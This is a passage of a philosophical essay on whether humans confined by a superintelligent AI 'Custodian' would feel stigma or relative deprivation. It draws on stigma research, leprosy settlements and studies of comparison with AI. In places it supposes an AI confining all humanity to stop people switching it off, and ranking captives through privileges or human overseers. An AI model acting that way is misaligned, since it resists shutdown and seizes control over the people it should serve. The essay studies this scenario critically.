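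People can lose status only if there is someone whose respect they can lose. The people who respected a captive before custody would now be captives too, with no obvious reason to respect him less. It is hard to say whether an AI can hold anyone in low regard, but discrimination doesn't depend on that. Link and Phelan describe "structural" discrimination, in which people end up worse off without anyone acting on a stereotype at the time. For instance, because of past stigma, many clinics for people with schizophrenia are in poor neighbourhoods with more crime and pollution, so their patients face both. Similarly, a Custodian with no opinion of humans could give them whatever land its machines had no use for.

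Link and Phelan suggest four tests of whether a group has the power to stigmatise another: whether it can make the difference widely known, whether it can get the culture to accept the stereotype, whether it can enforce the separation, and whether it controls access to important things such as jobs, housing and health care. The Custodian would control all housing and health care, and its walls would enforce the separation. It could presumably broadcast whatever it liked. But it might not get human culture to accept a low opinion of humans, since the captives could disagree. In that case it would have far more power over them than free people have over prisoners, but less power to make them ashamed.

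Captives could easily agree that a man who informed on his neighbours was contemptible. But if the Custodian assigned the rooms and the rations, their contempt couldn't deprive him of either. By Link and Phelan's definition, he would be no more stigmatised than the "pill pushers" were, though he might still be miserable if nobody would eat with him. If the Custodian let captives decide who got the better rooms, they would have the power to stigmatise him.

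People confined together would still have plenty of reasons to stigmatise one another. Müller, in *Stigma, the Moral Career of a Concept*, points out that many readers overlook the end of Goffman's book, which rejects the idea that people divide neatly into the stigmatised and the normal. Goffman joked that only one man in America had nothing to blush about. He was young, married, white, urban, northern, heterosexual and Protestant, a father with a college education, a full-time job, a good complexion and a recent record in sports, and everyone else fell short in some way. Goffman concluded that everyone stigmatises others at some times and is stigmatised at others.

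Universal custody would remove only one of the many stigmas Goffman lists, that of imprisonment. A badly burned woman would still have her scars. A man already serving a sentence for fraud when custody began would no longer stand out for being locked up, but his neighbours would still know what he had done.

### When everyone has the same mark

In *To Deny or Not to Deny Disability*, the disability activist Vic Finkelstein (1975) imagined a village where using a wheelchair, which usually sets people apart, is normal. At least a thousand wheelchair users live there and run the village themselves. Able-bodied people rarely visit. The villagers own the shops, teach in the colleges and drive the buses. Because nobody stands up, their architects make the doors five feet high, and this soon becomes the legal standard.

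Then a few able-bodied people have to move in. They keep hitting their heads, and their backs ache from walking bent double. The village doctors, who also use wheelchairs, diagnose a "loss or reduction of functional ability" and prescribe helmets and braces. Employers won't hire the newcomers. One of them applies to be a television interviewer, but a doctor finds him unfit because the cameras would show only the top of his helmet. Shops collect small change for them in upturned helmets. When they finally suggest making the doors higher, some villagers accuse them of failing to adjust.

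Finkelstein meant to show that society disables people by ignoring their bodies when it builds things. His story also supports the idea that a mark stops being a stigma when everyone has it, since using a wheelchair disgraces nobody in the village. Able-bodied people still exist elsewhere, but the villagers hardly ever see them and live by their own standards. A confined population might therefore stop feeling disgraced even if a free one still existed.

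Finkelstein's villagers have "full management and democratic rights", and captives would not. They couldn't change the height of a door unless the Custodian agreed. If it built everything for its own machines, with locks that no human hand could turn, everyone would be in the position of the bruised newcomers. The villagers also started looking down on others as soon as they had the chance, which suggests that captives might treat any minority among them the same way.

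An invented village can't show how real people would behave, and philosophers disagree about whether disability would still reduce well-being without prejudice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, some hold that it reduces well-being only through stigma and discrimination, while others believe that blind, deaf or paraplegic people would be worse off even in a world that never discriminated against them. The first view is harder to hold about captivity. One can imagine a town designed so that using a wheelchair is no disadvantage, but a locked gate is a disadvantage to anyone who wants to go through it, however well the town is designed.

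Deafness seems to have lost its stigma on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. Groce (1985), in *Everyone here spoke sign language*, reports that in the nineteenth century one islander in 155 was born deaf, compared with one American in 5,728. The hearing islanders spoke both English and a local sign language. Decades later, Groce asked a woman in her early nineties about two men, Isaiah and David, and the woman remembered that both had been very good fishermen. When Groce asked whether they hadn't both been deaf, the woman answered, "Yes, come to think of it, I guess they both were." Most islanders could name only one or two deaf people until Groce read them a list, and they never spoke of "the deaf" as a group.

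However, one in 155 is less than 1 percent. Deafness was more common in one corner of the island, but in general the deaf were a small minority. They seem to have escaped stigma because their hearing neighbours had learned to talk to them. If that is right, free people could do a lot to reduce the stigma of prisoners without joining them in prison. The Vineyard is consistent with the argument's premise that free people are the source of the stigma, but it also suggests that what they believe and do matters more than whether they exist.

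The island's history may also be less idyllic than it sounds. The last person with the hereditary deafness had died by the early 1950s, so the memories in Groce's book come from hearing people, who might not have noticed every slight. Kusters notes in *Deaf utopias* that many Deaf people regard the old Vineyard as a utopia. The linguists Justin Power and Richard Meier are more cautious, and argue in *The historical demography of the Martha's Vineyard signing community* (2024) that the signing community began only in 1785 and developed on its own for roughly 40 years before deaf education connected it with the mainland.

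Three deaf women and girls left Martha's Vineyard in 1825 for a new school in Connecticut, according to an account given to the Vineyard Gazette. One deaf woman apparently pleaded with her father for seven years to let her go there. Many students came back with deaf spouses from the mainland. Power objects to telling this as the end of an Eden, because the deaf islanders chose to join a larger deaf community. Their neighbours accepted them, but they still wanted to see more of the world than one island. People confined together might also want to see more of the world, even if they felt no stigma.

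### The leprosy settlement at Kalaupapa

For over a century, Hawaii sent people with leprosy (Hansen's disease) to Kalaupapa, an isolated peninsula. The Hawaii Department of Health puts the number at more than 8,000. They were confined together, as all of humanity would be in this scenario, but the public outside remained free. The state lifted the quarantine in 1969, after doctors had found a cure, yet many residents chose to stay.

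Some of them stayed because of how people outside had treated them. The National Park Service's *In Their Own Words* quotes a woman who was "paroled" in 1966 after thirty years. She wrote to her mother that she was cured and could come home, but her mother told her not to and refused even a visit. The daughter, who was disfigured, thought her mother would have been ashamed of her in front of friends. On another page, the National Park Service quotes a former patient whose family also said not to come back. This person thought life outside was no longer so bad, but still didn't feel comfortable there. A resident named Malo, who left and went on to study, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that "even after you're cured, society will not let you heal".

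This fits the argument well. Leprosy had disgraced these people among outsiders but, it seems, not among each other. A man who arrived as a child remembered everyone in the settlement treating him as their own and spoiling him. If the woman's mother and all her mother's friends had been confined too, the mother would have had much less reason to turn her away. *Stigma Interventions and Research for International Health* claims that what a highly stigmatised disease means to people may cause as much suffering as its symptoms, or more.

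Stigma wasn't the only reason people stayed, though. One resident, Harada, had lost most of his fingers, and asked CBS News, "What am I going to do outside?" Honolulu Civil Beat's *A Dwindling Kalaupapa Population Honors 1st Exiles With Tributes And Tears* (2023) reports that some had never known another home. The state had guaranteed the patients a home for life, according to National Parks Traveler. A settlement can feel like home and still not make up for what people lost by going there. Officials took newborns from their parents for fear that the babies would catch the disease. Some couples had their babies at night and kept everyone quiet so that the nurses wouldn't hear.

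The staff also made patients feel inferior, sometimes just by the way they arranged a room. Olivia Robello Breitha, a resident, recalled that the administrator used to sit behind a railing while the patient sat on a bench against the wall. A new superintendent, Lawrence Judd, took down the railing, and then a chain-link fence in the visitors' quarters. She said this made patients feel that they "almost belonged to the human race again", though the public was probably no less afraid of leprosy than before. At the national leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, the director Frederick Johansen let patients marry and live together. Time's *Battle over Leprosy* credits Carville under him with helping a generation of patients feel like normal human beings, at least psychologically.

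So people who run an institution can add to its inmates' stigma or relieve it, whatever the public thinks. A considerate Custodian could presumably relieve it too, and a careless one could add to it by putting up railings. But Breitha's railing separated her from a man who could have shaken her hand and preferred not to. Captives might take a barrier between themselves and a machine less personally, as people do with the fence around an electricity substation.

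### A new label for the same life

In all these cases, a person's label changed together with the people around him, his surroundings or both. People whose label changed while their lives stayed the same would be more informative. This is roughly what happens when someone who has been unemployed for a long time reaches retirement. He still isn't working, but people stop expecting him to have a job.

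In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) followed people through retirement between 1984 and 2009, using the same German household survey as Clark and colleagues. They counted people as long-term unemployed if they had been out of work for at least the two years before retiring. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 each year.

| Situation before retiring | Number of people | Average satisfaction before | Average satisfaction after |
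|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Long-term unemployed | 696 | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The gap between the two groups shrank by about a third. For comparison, VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* cites research in which getting married raised life satisfaction by only 0.2 points. Individual changes varied a lot around the average, with 43 percent of the unemployed becoming more satisfied when they retired and 27 percent becoming less satisfied.

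Some of the improvement could have other causes. The unemployed people's incomes rose by about 6 percent on retirement, and those who had been looking for work could stop. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for both, as well as for changes in health and family life, and men with no earlier spells of unemployment still gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. Women in the same position gained almost nothing, though women who had been unemployed several times gained a good deal. People might also choose to retire when they feel optimistic. But German law obliged many of the long-term unemployed to retire once they could claim a pension, and Hetschko and colleagues found a larger gain among people who did not choose when to retire.

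After retiring, people who had been unemployed still scored about 0.7 points lower on satisfaction than other retirees. Their lower incomes and poorer health could explain the remaining gap. According to VoxEU, once the researchers allowed for such differences, the formerly unemployed returned to the level of satisfaction they had reported before losing their jobs.

This is some of the best available evidence that a label hurts in its own right, but it doesn't show that the hurt would end only if better-placed people disappeared. Unemployed men felt better when they retired because the rule that a man should have a job no longer applied to them, even though most men they knew were still working.

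To explain this, Hetschko and colleagues use a theory from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. They suppose that people belong to social categories, each with its own norms, and gain "identity utility", *I*, by living up to them. An unemployed person gains when he retires because

*I*(retirement age, not employed) > *I*(working age, not employed).

A captive can fall short as a member of one category but not another, even though his situation is the same in both. If he is classed as an adult, and adults are supposed to run their own lives, he falls short. Confining everyone else doesn't change that by itself, because every adult could fall short of the same norm at once. He would be better off if he moved into a category whose members aren't supposed to run their own lives, or if the norm for adults changed.

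The norm might well change after everyone had broken it for thirty years. But a new category works only for people who accept it. Hetschko and colleagues left out retirees who intended to go back to work, and they warn that a government can force people to retire but can't make them accept being retired. A captive still planning to escape would resemble the retirees they left out. Retirement is also respectable because people think pensioners have earned their rest, and it isn't clear what captives could say they had earned.

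Removing stigma may also bring only limited relief. In earlier research that Hetschko and colleagues describe, long-term unemployed people had about the same mixture of good and bad feelings during an ordinary day as employed people, although they were less satisfied with their lives. If stigma affects how people judge their lives more than how they feel during the day, removing it might make captives think better of their lives without making their days much more pleasant.

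### Self-stigma

Some people despise themselves even though no one has mistreated them. Link and Phelan describe how this can happen with mental illness. Children pick up the idea that most people reject the mentally ill and think them less competent. The idea does them no harm until they become ill themselves. Then they start to wonder whether people will reject them too, and this can happen before anyone has treated them badly.

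Almost everyone alive has picked up similar ideas about prisoners. But the harm in Link and Phelan's account comes largely from expecting rejection, and captives would soon find out that nobody was rejecting them for being confined. The fear might last a while, because people can be slow to give up an expectation, but they would have daily evidence that it was wrong.

Shame that doesn't depend on what others will do may last longer. Goffman quotes a memoir by Katharine Hathaway, who learned to walk again after a long illness and then went alone to look at herself in a long mirror, because she didn't want anyone to know how she felt. She had thought of herself as a healthy, ordinary person and couldn't believe what she saw, but she saw that her eyes were "hot with shame". Goffman used her story to show that people can hate themselves even when they are alone. He considered it pivotal that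 people with a stigma usually share everyone else's beliefs about what a person should be.

Hathaway was alone in the room, but she knew there were straight-backed people on the other side of the door and that she would have to face them. Her shame shows that stigma doesn't require an audience in the room. It can't show whether shame would last if the audience ceased to exist, and no study could, because people who feel ashamed have always had others to feel ashamed in front of.

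Stigma would also depend on which standards captives failed to meet. Few would think they had committed a crime, but people learn before custody that adults should earn a living, protect their children and not depend on handouts, all of which would be difficult in a well-supplied cell. A father who had been proud of supporting his family might feel useless when the Custodian fed them better than he had, even if he saw no other father doing well. Someone who used to despise people on benefits might have an especially hard time, unless he decided, as people often do, that his own case was different.

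A person confined along with everyone else would have a good excuse, since he had no choice, and everyone he knew could offer him the same one. Goffman also described people who fail to live up to what the wider society expects and hardly mind, because they have "identity beliefs" of their own. He mentioned tales about Mennonites and very orthodox Jews, who may feel that they are fully human and that the rest of society falls short. A single convict would struggle to keep such beliefs when everyone around him disagreed, but a community can do so much more easily, and under universal custody that community would include everyone.

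### Wrongdoing and inferiority

The moral rejection Sykes described was a response to wrongdoing, so it belongs with Goffman's blemishes of character. Captives who had committed no crime need not face it. But a Custodian might still treat humans as inferior, as conquerors may treat the conquered, which would be closer to Goffman's tribal stigma.

A convict can do more to escape stigma than someone confined for being human. He can finish his sentence and move to a town where nobody knows him, although Goffman noted that people who correct a failing often become known for having corrected it. The captive couldn't stop being human, and his children would inherit his position. However, he would have less to reproach himself with than a convict, who may privately agree with the verdict against him. He would also be more likely to think the judgement ridiculous.

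A Custodian could try to combine them by holding all living humans responsible for wars, extinctions or the treatment of animals. Goffman observed that people who stigmatise others often invent a theory to explain the others' supposed inferiority, and may treat a person's defect as a punishment for what his parents or his tribe did. Some captives would find the Custodian's accusation hard to dismiss, but shared guilt seems to embarrass people less than individual guilt does. Many Christians believe that everyone is born sinful, and they aren't usually embarrassed about it in front of other people, though they may be deeply ashamed before God.

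Perhaps the most likely charge is that humans are dangerous. Müller describes the criminologist Stacey Hannem's idea of structural stigma, which arises when institutions manage a population that they regard as risky or immoral. An AI that confined humans to stop them from switching it off, or from killing each other, would be treating all of humanity as a risky population. It wouldn't have to despise anyone, and the captives might even agree about the risk. They would still lose their freedom because of a judgement about what humans are like, and one person's good behaviour might not change that judgement. Whether this would feel like disgrace depends on whether people can feel ranked below a machine.

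## Comparison with AI custodians and with fellow captives

Prisoners know that prison officers go home at the end of a shift. An AI system would have no home, family or holidays, so captives would have fewer ordinary things to envy it for. But it would have far more power over them than any officer has over a prisoner. If captives minded the AI's power as much as prisoners mind ranking below free people, the AI would replace free people as their point of comparison, and the argument's last premise would fail. It would also fail if captives envied each other instead.

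### Whether people compare themselves with machines

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed a theory of social comparison in 1954. According to *The Comparative Trap* (Zhang and Lee, 2026), the theory holds that people who lack a clear standard for judging their abilities compare themselves with others. The similarity hypothesis adds that they prefer to compare themselves with similar people. A club runner who wants to know whether she is fast will check the times of other women her age, and she won't mind being slower than a horse.

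By this reasoning, a superintelligence's abilities shouldn't trouble captives much more than a horse's speed troubles a runner. Chess gives the idea some support, since players still care a great deal about which humans they can beat, even though computers have played better than any human for decades.

Losing a job matters more to most people than losing a chess game. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) studied job loss in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic design. Participants read about a firm that had to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge this as outsiders and others to imagine that they were about to lose their own jobs.

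Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67 percent of people who imagined someone else losing a job preferred a human replacement, compared with 40 percent of those who imagined losing their own. How sad, frustrated or angry people felt showed the same reversal. People thought a robot replacement threatened their self-worth less than a human one did.

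The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports on 11 scenario studies and surveys of over 2,000 people from Europe and North America. It attributes the finding in its title to a tendency to compare oneself less with machines than with other people. Participants also felt less threat to their self-worth when they imagined losing their job to a person who relied on technology such as AI, presumably because they could tell themselves that the newcomer was no more talented and just had better tools. A captive of AI custodians could likewise tell himself that no other human had outdone him.

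These results favour the argument, but they come from a much milder situation than custody. A worker who loses his job to a robot can still go home, and the robot doesn't control his daily life. Most participants only imagined losing their jobs, although people who had recently become unemployed reacted similarly. The machines of 2019 were also far weaker than today's. Nobody could yet ask a chatbot to draft a report or write a working program, so it was easier to think of a robot as just a cheap tool.

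Granulo and colleagues also found that participants saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future than human replacements were. Puntoni explained in Erasmus University's *Most workers would prefer to be replaced by a robot* (2019) that people realise the gap between a robot's abilities and their own may be permanent. A captive might similarly feel less humiliated by a machine than by a human jailer but more afraid of what it would do next. He would still suffer from that fear, though it wouldn't count as comparative pain.

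### Comparison with more capable machines

More recent research shows that people do compare themselves with machines, at least when both are doing the same task. *Who's better* describes an experiment in which people worked next to a robot without interacting with it. Those whose robot outperformed them lost self-esteem and confidence in their abilities and worked less accurately, compared with people whose robot did equally well or worse. But all the participants worked beside robots, so the experiment can't show whether being outperformed by a human would have hurt them more.

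Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence*, found that comparison with AI can also make people feel better. They showed people jokes, stories or pictures and told them that either an AI or a human peer had made them. People who thought an AI had made the work became more confident that they could do such things themselves. Reich and Teeny attribute this to people seeing AI as a weak competitor in creative work. The effect was smaller in factual subjects, where people considered AI their equal or better.

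People can compare themselves with a machine, and how they feel afterwards depends partly on whether they think it is better than they are. A superintelligence would be better at nearly everything, which would leave captives few chances to feel superior to it. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, says that people whom AI outperforms at work can feel inferior and begin to doubt themselves, and that they also trust the AI less.

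Comparison with an AI custodian may be milder than comparison with a person. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a long-running exercise study in which some participants had human peers and others had AI agents. Those with AI peers described the comparison as gentler and less emotional. It helped them judge how active they were, but they found it hard to feel they were really competing.

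*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) is the most direct study of people comparing their abilities with AI. It surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China about how much they compared their professional abilities with AI, then interviewed 20 others. The more students compared themselves with AI, the more anxious they were about it taking their jobs (a correlation of 0.52). But they were also more motivated to learn to use it (0.50) and tended to value their profession slightly more.

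These are correlations from a single survey, and students may compare themselves with AI because they are already anxious. But the combination of anxiety and motivation fits a distinction Wang and colleagues draw from earlier research. Seeing someone do better can discourage people by drawing attention to the gap, or encourage them by showing what they could learn. Discouragement is more likely when the ability matters to them and the gap looks hard to close.

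This distinction and the similarity hypothesis lead to opposite predictions about comparison with a superintelligence. The comparison should be as discouraging as possible because people could never close the gap. But the gap would also be so large that people might stop comparing themselves with it, just as the runner does not compare himself with the horse.

Which happens probably depends on what captives need their abilities for. A journalism student has to worry about AI because he hopes to earn a living by writing. A captive with free food and a room for life has no job to lose, so he might write stories for his neighbours without caring that the Custodian could write better ones, just as people still knit jumpers even though machines can make them. In this respect he might be better off than the students.

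But he can't give up his interest in where he lives or whether he may leave, and the Custodian would decide both. These experiments tested how people feel about a machine that is better at searching, writing or drawing, not one that has power over them. Someone could be indifferent to an AI's talent for poetry and still resent being confined by it.

### Accepting help from a machine

People in universal custody would also constantly receive help they hadn't asked for. Help can be embarrassing because it may imply that the recipient couldn't have managed alone. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether it matters who gives the help.

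In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, and others received an unexpected message offering it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". The table gives the average scores, and a higher score means the help threatened participants' view of themselves more.

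| Helper | The worker asked for help | The help came unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unasked-for help was about as threatening from the AI as from the colleague, and the small difference could be due to chance. When workers had asked for help, it was more threatening from the AI, by about half a standard deviation. Harari and Amir suggest that people accept a colleague's help more easily because they expect to return the favour one day, which they can't do for ChatGPT.

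A second experiment with 571 workers used an imaginary AI assistant inside PowerPoint. Some participants had asked for its help. For others, it either offered help and waited for permission or drafted the presentation without asking. Participants found both kinds of unrequested help more threatening than requested help, with average threat ratings of 2.93 and 2.84 compared with 2.47. Waiting for permission made no clear difference to how threatening the unrequested help was.

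If captives reacted in the same way, a Custodian couldn't avoid the problem just by being polite, because it would provide everything without their asking and they would have little to give in return. In the experiments, people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, but captives might have no other source of food.

Workers in the experiments read a short description of one exchange and rated it immediately, so the results can't show whether the feeling would last. People don't feel incompetent for using tap water instead of fetching it from a well. Captives might soon find being given food and heating just as ordinary, while help with raising their children might continue to hurt. Harari and Amir chose a presentation because people see their performance at work as part of who they are.

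Not every experiment finds AI more threatening than a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 296 people imagined approving bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague, then learned that their team had lent borrowers more than they could repay. People with an AI partner didn't report significantly more threat to their self-worth than people with a human one, but they took more of the blame. They rated their own share of the responsibility at 59 out of 100 on average, compared with 48 for people with a human partner.

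Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see a workplace AI as less autonomous than a human, so working with one reminds them of their own autonomy and protects their self-worth. A Custodian would have the opposite effect, because it would have much more autonomy than the captives. The bank experiment's finding of no extra threat is therefore poor evidence about custody. If anything, Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation implies that a machine threatens people more when it gives the orders.

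### When low-ranked groups compare upward

Captives might also compare humans as a group with the Custodian. Social identity theory, which concerns the self-esteem people draw from their groups, suggests that members of a low-ranked group are more likely to compare it with a higher-ranked one if they see the ranking as illegitimate or think it could change. If the ranking seems both fair and permanent, they are more likely to accept it and compare themselves with each other.

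Most people would at first see rule by a superintelligence as illegitimate, because nobody would have given the Custodian the right to confine them. It might claim that right because it was wiser, and people do sometimes accept authority based on superior ability. Passengers let a captain steer because he knows how, but his skill doesn't give him the right to keep them on board after the ship has docked. Similarly, a Custodian's wisdom wouldn't obviously give it the right to confine everyone.

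People might see the confinement as fairer if humans had voted for it, perhaps to end a nuclear war, though their grandchildren might disagree because they had never voted on it.

The stronger the Custodian looked, the more permanent its rule would seem. In the first months, captives might expect a rebellion to succeed or the machines to break down. The Custodian's higher position would then seem both unfair and open to change, and people would have reason to keep comparing what they had with what it had. If the Custodian showed no weakness for several decades, they might still consider its position unfair but think about it less. So captives might resent the Custodian more if they thought they could defeat it, even if it treated them no worse.

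The Custodian's form may also affect how much captives envy it. Wang and colleagues describe earlier research, covering seven studies, in which humanlike robots made employees feel less secure in their jobs, partly because the employees compared themselves with the robots. A Custodian with a human-looking body and a large house would probably attract more envy than one that captives encountered only as a locked door and a voice, so an AI that wanted calm captives would have a good reason not to appear human.

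Anger at a machine might also be harder to organise. In the Technical University of Munich's article, Fuchs speculates that employee representatives may respond less strongly to job losses from automation than from outsourcing, which researchers could test. If he is right, captives might feel less united against an AI than prisoners do against their guards.

I expect captives would envy the Custodian less than prisoners envy free people, because they could hardly imagine wanting most of an AI's life for themselves. They would still want the power it has over their lives. Prisoners envy free people for other things too, but control over their own lives may well be the most important.

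### Being kept as a pet

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of a future controlled by computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even this outcome would make humans slaves. His argument doesn't depend on humans envying the machines or suffering.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. On this account, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. It can dominate the other without ever interfering. For example, a dog with a kind owner may be free to go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

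Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be like a benevolent dictator, even if it interfered only for people's own good. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Citizens can do this to a government, but by assumption humans couldn't do it to a superintelligence.

Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if the AI was certain never to want to harm anyone, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits. To remain free, people would need an AI that was incapable of acting against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He also warns that an AI with fixed motives might have a fixed and mistaken idea of their interests.

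I think the best reply to Sparrow concerns this last kind of AI. A slave has to please his master because the master's mood might change, but people would have no reason to flatter an AI whose concern for them truly couldn't change. They would be more like a town below a well-built dam, which holds back enough water to drown everyone but makes nobody a slave. Sparrow may be right that no one could build such an AI, but that engineering claim doesn't settle whether great power always makes others unfree.

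This reply might justify living alongside a harmless superintelligence, but it does little to justify universal custody. The Custodian would be keeping people locked in, whether or not they agreed, which goes further than merely being able to interfere with them. Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which humans should accept life as an AI's pets, but captives would not have had that choice unless they had agreed to custody beforehand.

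Sparrow's main claim is about whether captives would be wronged, since someone can be dominated and perfectly content, but he also predicts how they would feel. To pass Pettit's "eyeball test", people must be able to look each other in the eye without having to bow and scrape. Sparrow thinks humans would fail it with a superintelligence. He predicts that they would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, would find it hard to make plans, and might live in fear that their luck would run out. He compares this with the experience of many women and employees who have had to deal with someone who could make trouble for them at will.

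Such anxiety belongs to *B* in the earlier accounting, the suffering that has nothing to do with comparison or stigma, because people could fear even a master who was poorer and more miserable than they were. Crewe's interviews about staff reports showed that prisoners already know this anxiety well. If all of humanity were confined, captives would have no outsiders to appeal to, so this part of *B* could easily grow.

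How much the captives' fear grew would depend on how the Custodian behaved. A captive who had lived for forty years under clear rules that never changed might worry about the Custodian no more than people do about earthquakes. He would be just as dominated, in Pettit's sense, as on the first day, but much less afraid.

### Envy among equals

If the similarity hypothesis is right and people compare themselves mainly with others like them, captives are less likely to envy the Custodian but more likely to envy each other. Other captives are human, live in the same conditions and may be former neighbours or schoolmates. A slightly larger window in the next room could bother someone more than the Custodian's control of the planet.

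The Custodian could prevent some of this by giving everyone the same things. If all rooms and rations were equal, Yitzhaki's index would be zero for both. But captives would still differ in looks, health, charm and musical talent, and in whether the person they loved loved them back. With no careers or fortunes to compare, they might care more than free people do about these differences, or about skill at games such as table tennis.

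Equal treatment is also hard because people need different things. A man with bad knees needs a room on the ground floor, and a couple with five children needs more space than a couple with none. If the Custodian gave everyone identical rooms, the large family could fairly complain. If it gave the family a bigger flat, the childless couple might complain, and some captives would always suspect others of exaggerating their needs.

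Contact with the Custodian could become another source of envy. Zhang and Lee argue that people now compare their skill with AI and fear falling behind those who use it better. In their survey of 396 generative AI users in China, those who habitually compared themselves with others reported more fear of missing out, with a correlation of 0.50, and more problematic use of AI. The survey measured a general habit of comparison, so it doesn't show that AI had created a new kind of rivalry. But a Custodian that controlled everything would give people a far stronger reason for such rivalry. They might envy a captive whose skill at persuading it got his family moved to the seaside.

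### Rank as a way of keeping order

Prisons often make inmates unequal on purpose. Prisons in England and Wales, for example, put prisoners on different levels, from basic to enhanced, and give more privileges to those on higher levels. The threat of losing a privilege gives prisoners a reason to behave when no officer is watching.

A very powerful Custodian might not need to rank people, since it could watch everyone and stop a fight before it started. But a weaker one, or one that wanted to put as little effort as possible into humans, might find rank an easy way to keep them quiet. It could give better rooms to people who obeyed.

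Such a scheme would probably create more relative deprivation than its material differences suggest. A captive may eventually stop thinking of freedom as possible, but he could get a better room next month by behaving well. That makes him more like the airmen in Stouffer's study than the military policemen. If Stouffer was right, captives who often saw their neighbours move up would be more discontented than captives who never did.

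The scheme would also bring back blame. Nobody would be in custody through his own fault, but a man on the lowest level would be there because the Custodian had judged his conduct. His neighbours would know this from the size of his room. The label would have real consequences because the Custodian controlled what he received, so Link and Phelan's conditions for stigma could apply again.

Some captives would still prefer a ranked life to an equal one. Working towards a better room gives people something to do, and those who earned one might be proud of it. Yitzhaki's index doesn't measure this pride. But a Custodian could let people earn distinction in other ways, such as music competitions or a chess league, without making anyone's living conditions worse.

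Even if the Custodian treated everyone equally, captives might want a hierarchy of their own. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by Feng Yu and colleagues in China. In the first, 270 people read an article saying either that robots would replace human workers or that robots were a fad. Those who read about replacement felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control more strongly preferred clear hierarchies among humans. Yu thinks people turn to such hierarchies to make the world feel predictable again.

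The other two experiments suggest how a Custodian might prevent this. In one, with 400 people, the threatening article no longer increased the preference for hierarchy if participants had written about a time when they were in control. In the other, 458 people watched videos of robots either succeeding or struggling at tasks such as opening doors. Seeing capable robots increased the preference among people who had read that society was disorderly and unprepared for AI, but had no significant effect on those who had read that society had strong laws to deal with AI.

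So captives might be less inclined to rank each other if the Custodian kept to clear rules and let them make some decisions. The evidence for this is thin. All the participants were Chinese, and Yu warns that people in societies with more egalitarian values might react differently. Participants also only stated their preferences, just after reading an article or watching a video. People who like the idea of a hierarchy may like it much less once they are at the bottom.

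Captives would probably find it worst if the Custodian ruled through other humans. Some jailers have put inmates in charge of others. The best-known example is the kapos of the Nazi concentration camps, prisoners whom the SS appointed to supervise other prisoners, often in return for better food and treatment. A Custodian might do the same because humans understand each other well, or because captives would more readily take orders from a person.

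Human overseers would bring back most of the relative deprivation and stigma that universal custody was supposed to remove. The other captives would compare themselves with the overseers, who would be similar to them and whose position they could easily imagine having. The overseers could also despise the people below them, which the Custodian might be unable to do. If the Custodian let one captive in a hundred leave the compounds to help run them, about 80 million people could go out in the morning and come back at night while everyone else watched, much as prisoners watch officers go home.

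## Comparison with remembered and imagined freedom

A captive who envied neither the Custodian nor his neighbours could still envy his past self. Psychologists call this temporal comparison: people judge their present lives against their own past, or against the future they expect. It doesn't require a better-off group, and Runciman's conditions for relative deprivation allow for it. Resentment also requires a sense of unfairness. A man of sixty rarely resents running slower than he did at twenty, because nobody took his speed away. Captives could resent their loss of freedom because they would know who had taken it.

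Ordinary prisoners also remember being free, so these memories don't refute the premise that nothing would take the place of free humans. In the earlier accounting, the pain of remembering belongs to *B*, because it would continue if nobody better placed existed. With the invented scores from Yitzhaki's index, a captive on 20 who compares himself only with his former self on 100 has a reference group of two and a deprivation of 80 ÷ 2, or 40, whether the rest of humanity is free or confined.

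Memory therefore counts against the premise only if it hurts more once nobody is free. It might hurt more if people think more about their own past when they have no free humans to compare themselves with. It might also hurt less, because no visitors would come in from outside and remind them of what they are missing.

### How much the past matters

*Comparing comparisons* (Schlechter, Churbaji and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which researchers gave people false feedback about how their mental performance compared with other people's and with their own past performance. The participants relied mainly on the comparison with others. This makes it plausible that people would compare themselves with their past if they had no other comparison, but the experiments didn't test this, and captives would still have each other to compare themselves with.

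In everyday life, people report comparing themselves with their past or future selves about as often as with other people. Schlechter and colleagues reanalysed seven studies, each with between 306 and 1,121 participants, to see which kind of comparison was more closely related to depression, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar outcomes. Participants reported, for example, how often in the past three weeks they had thought that others were doing better, or that they used to do better. Both kinds were mostly moderately associated with the outcomes, and comparisons with others showed only a weak trend towards being more strongly associated.

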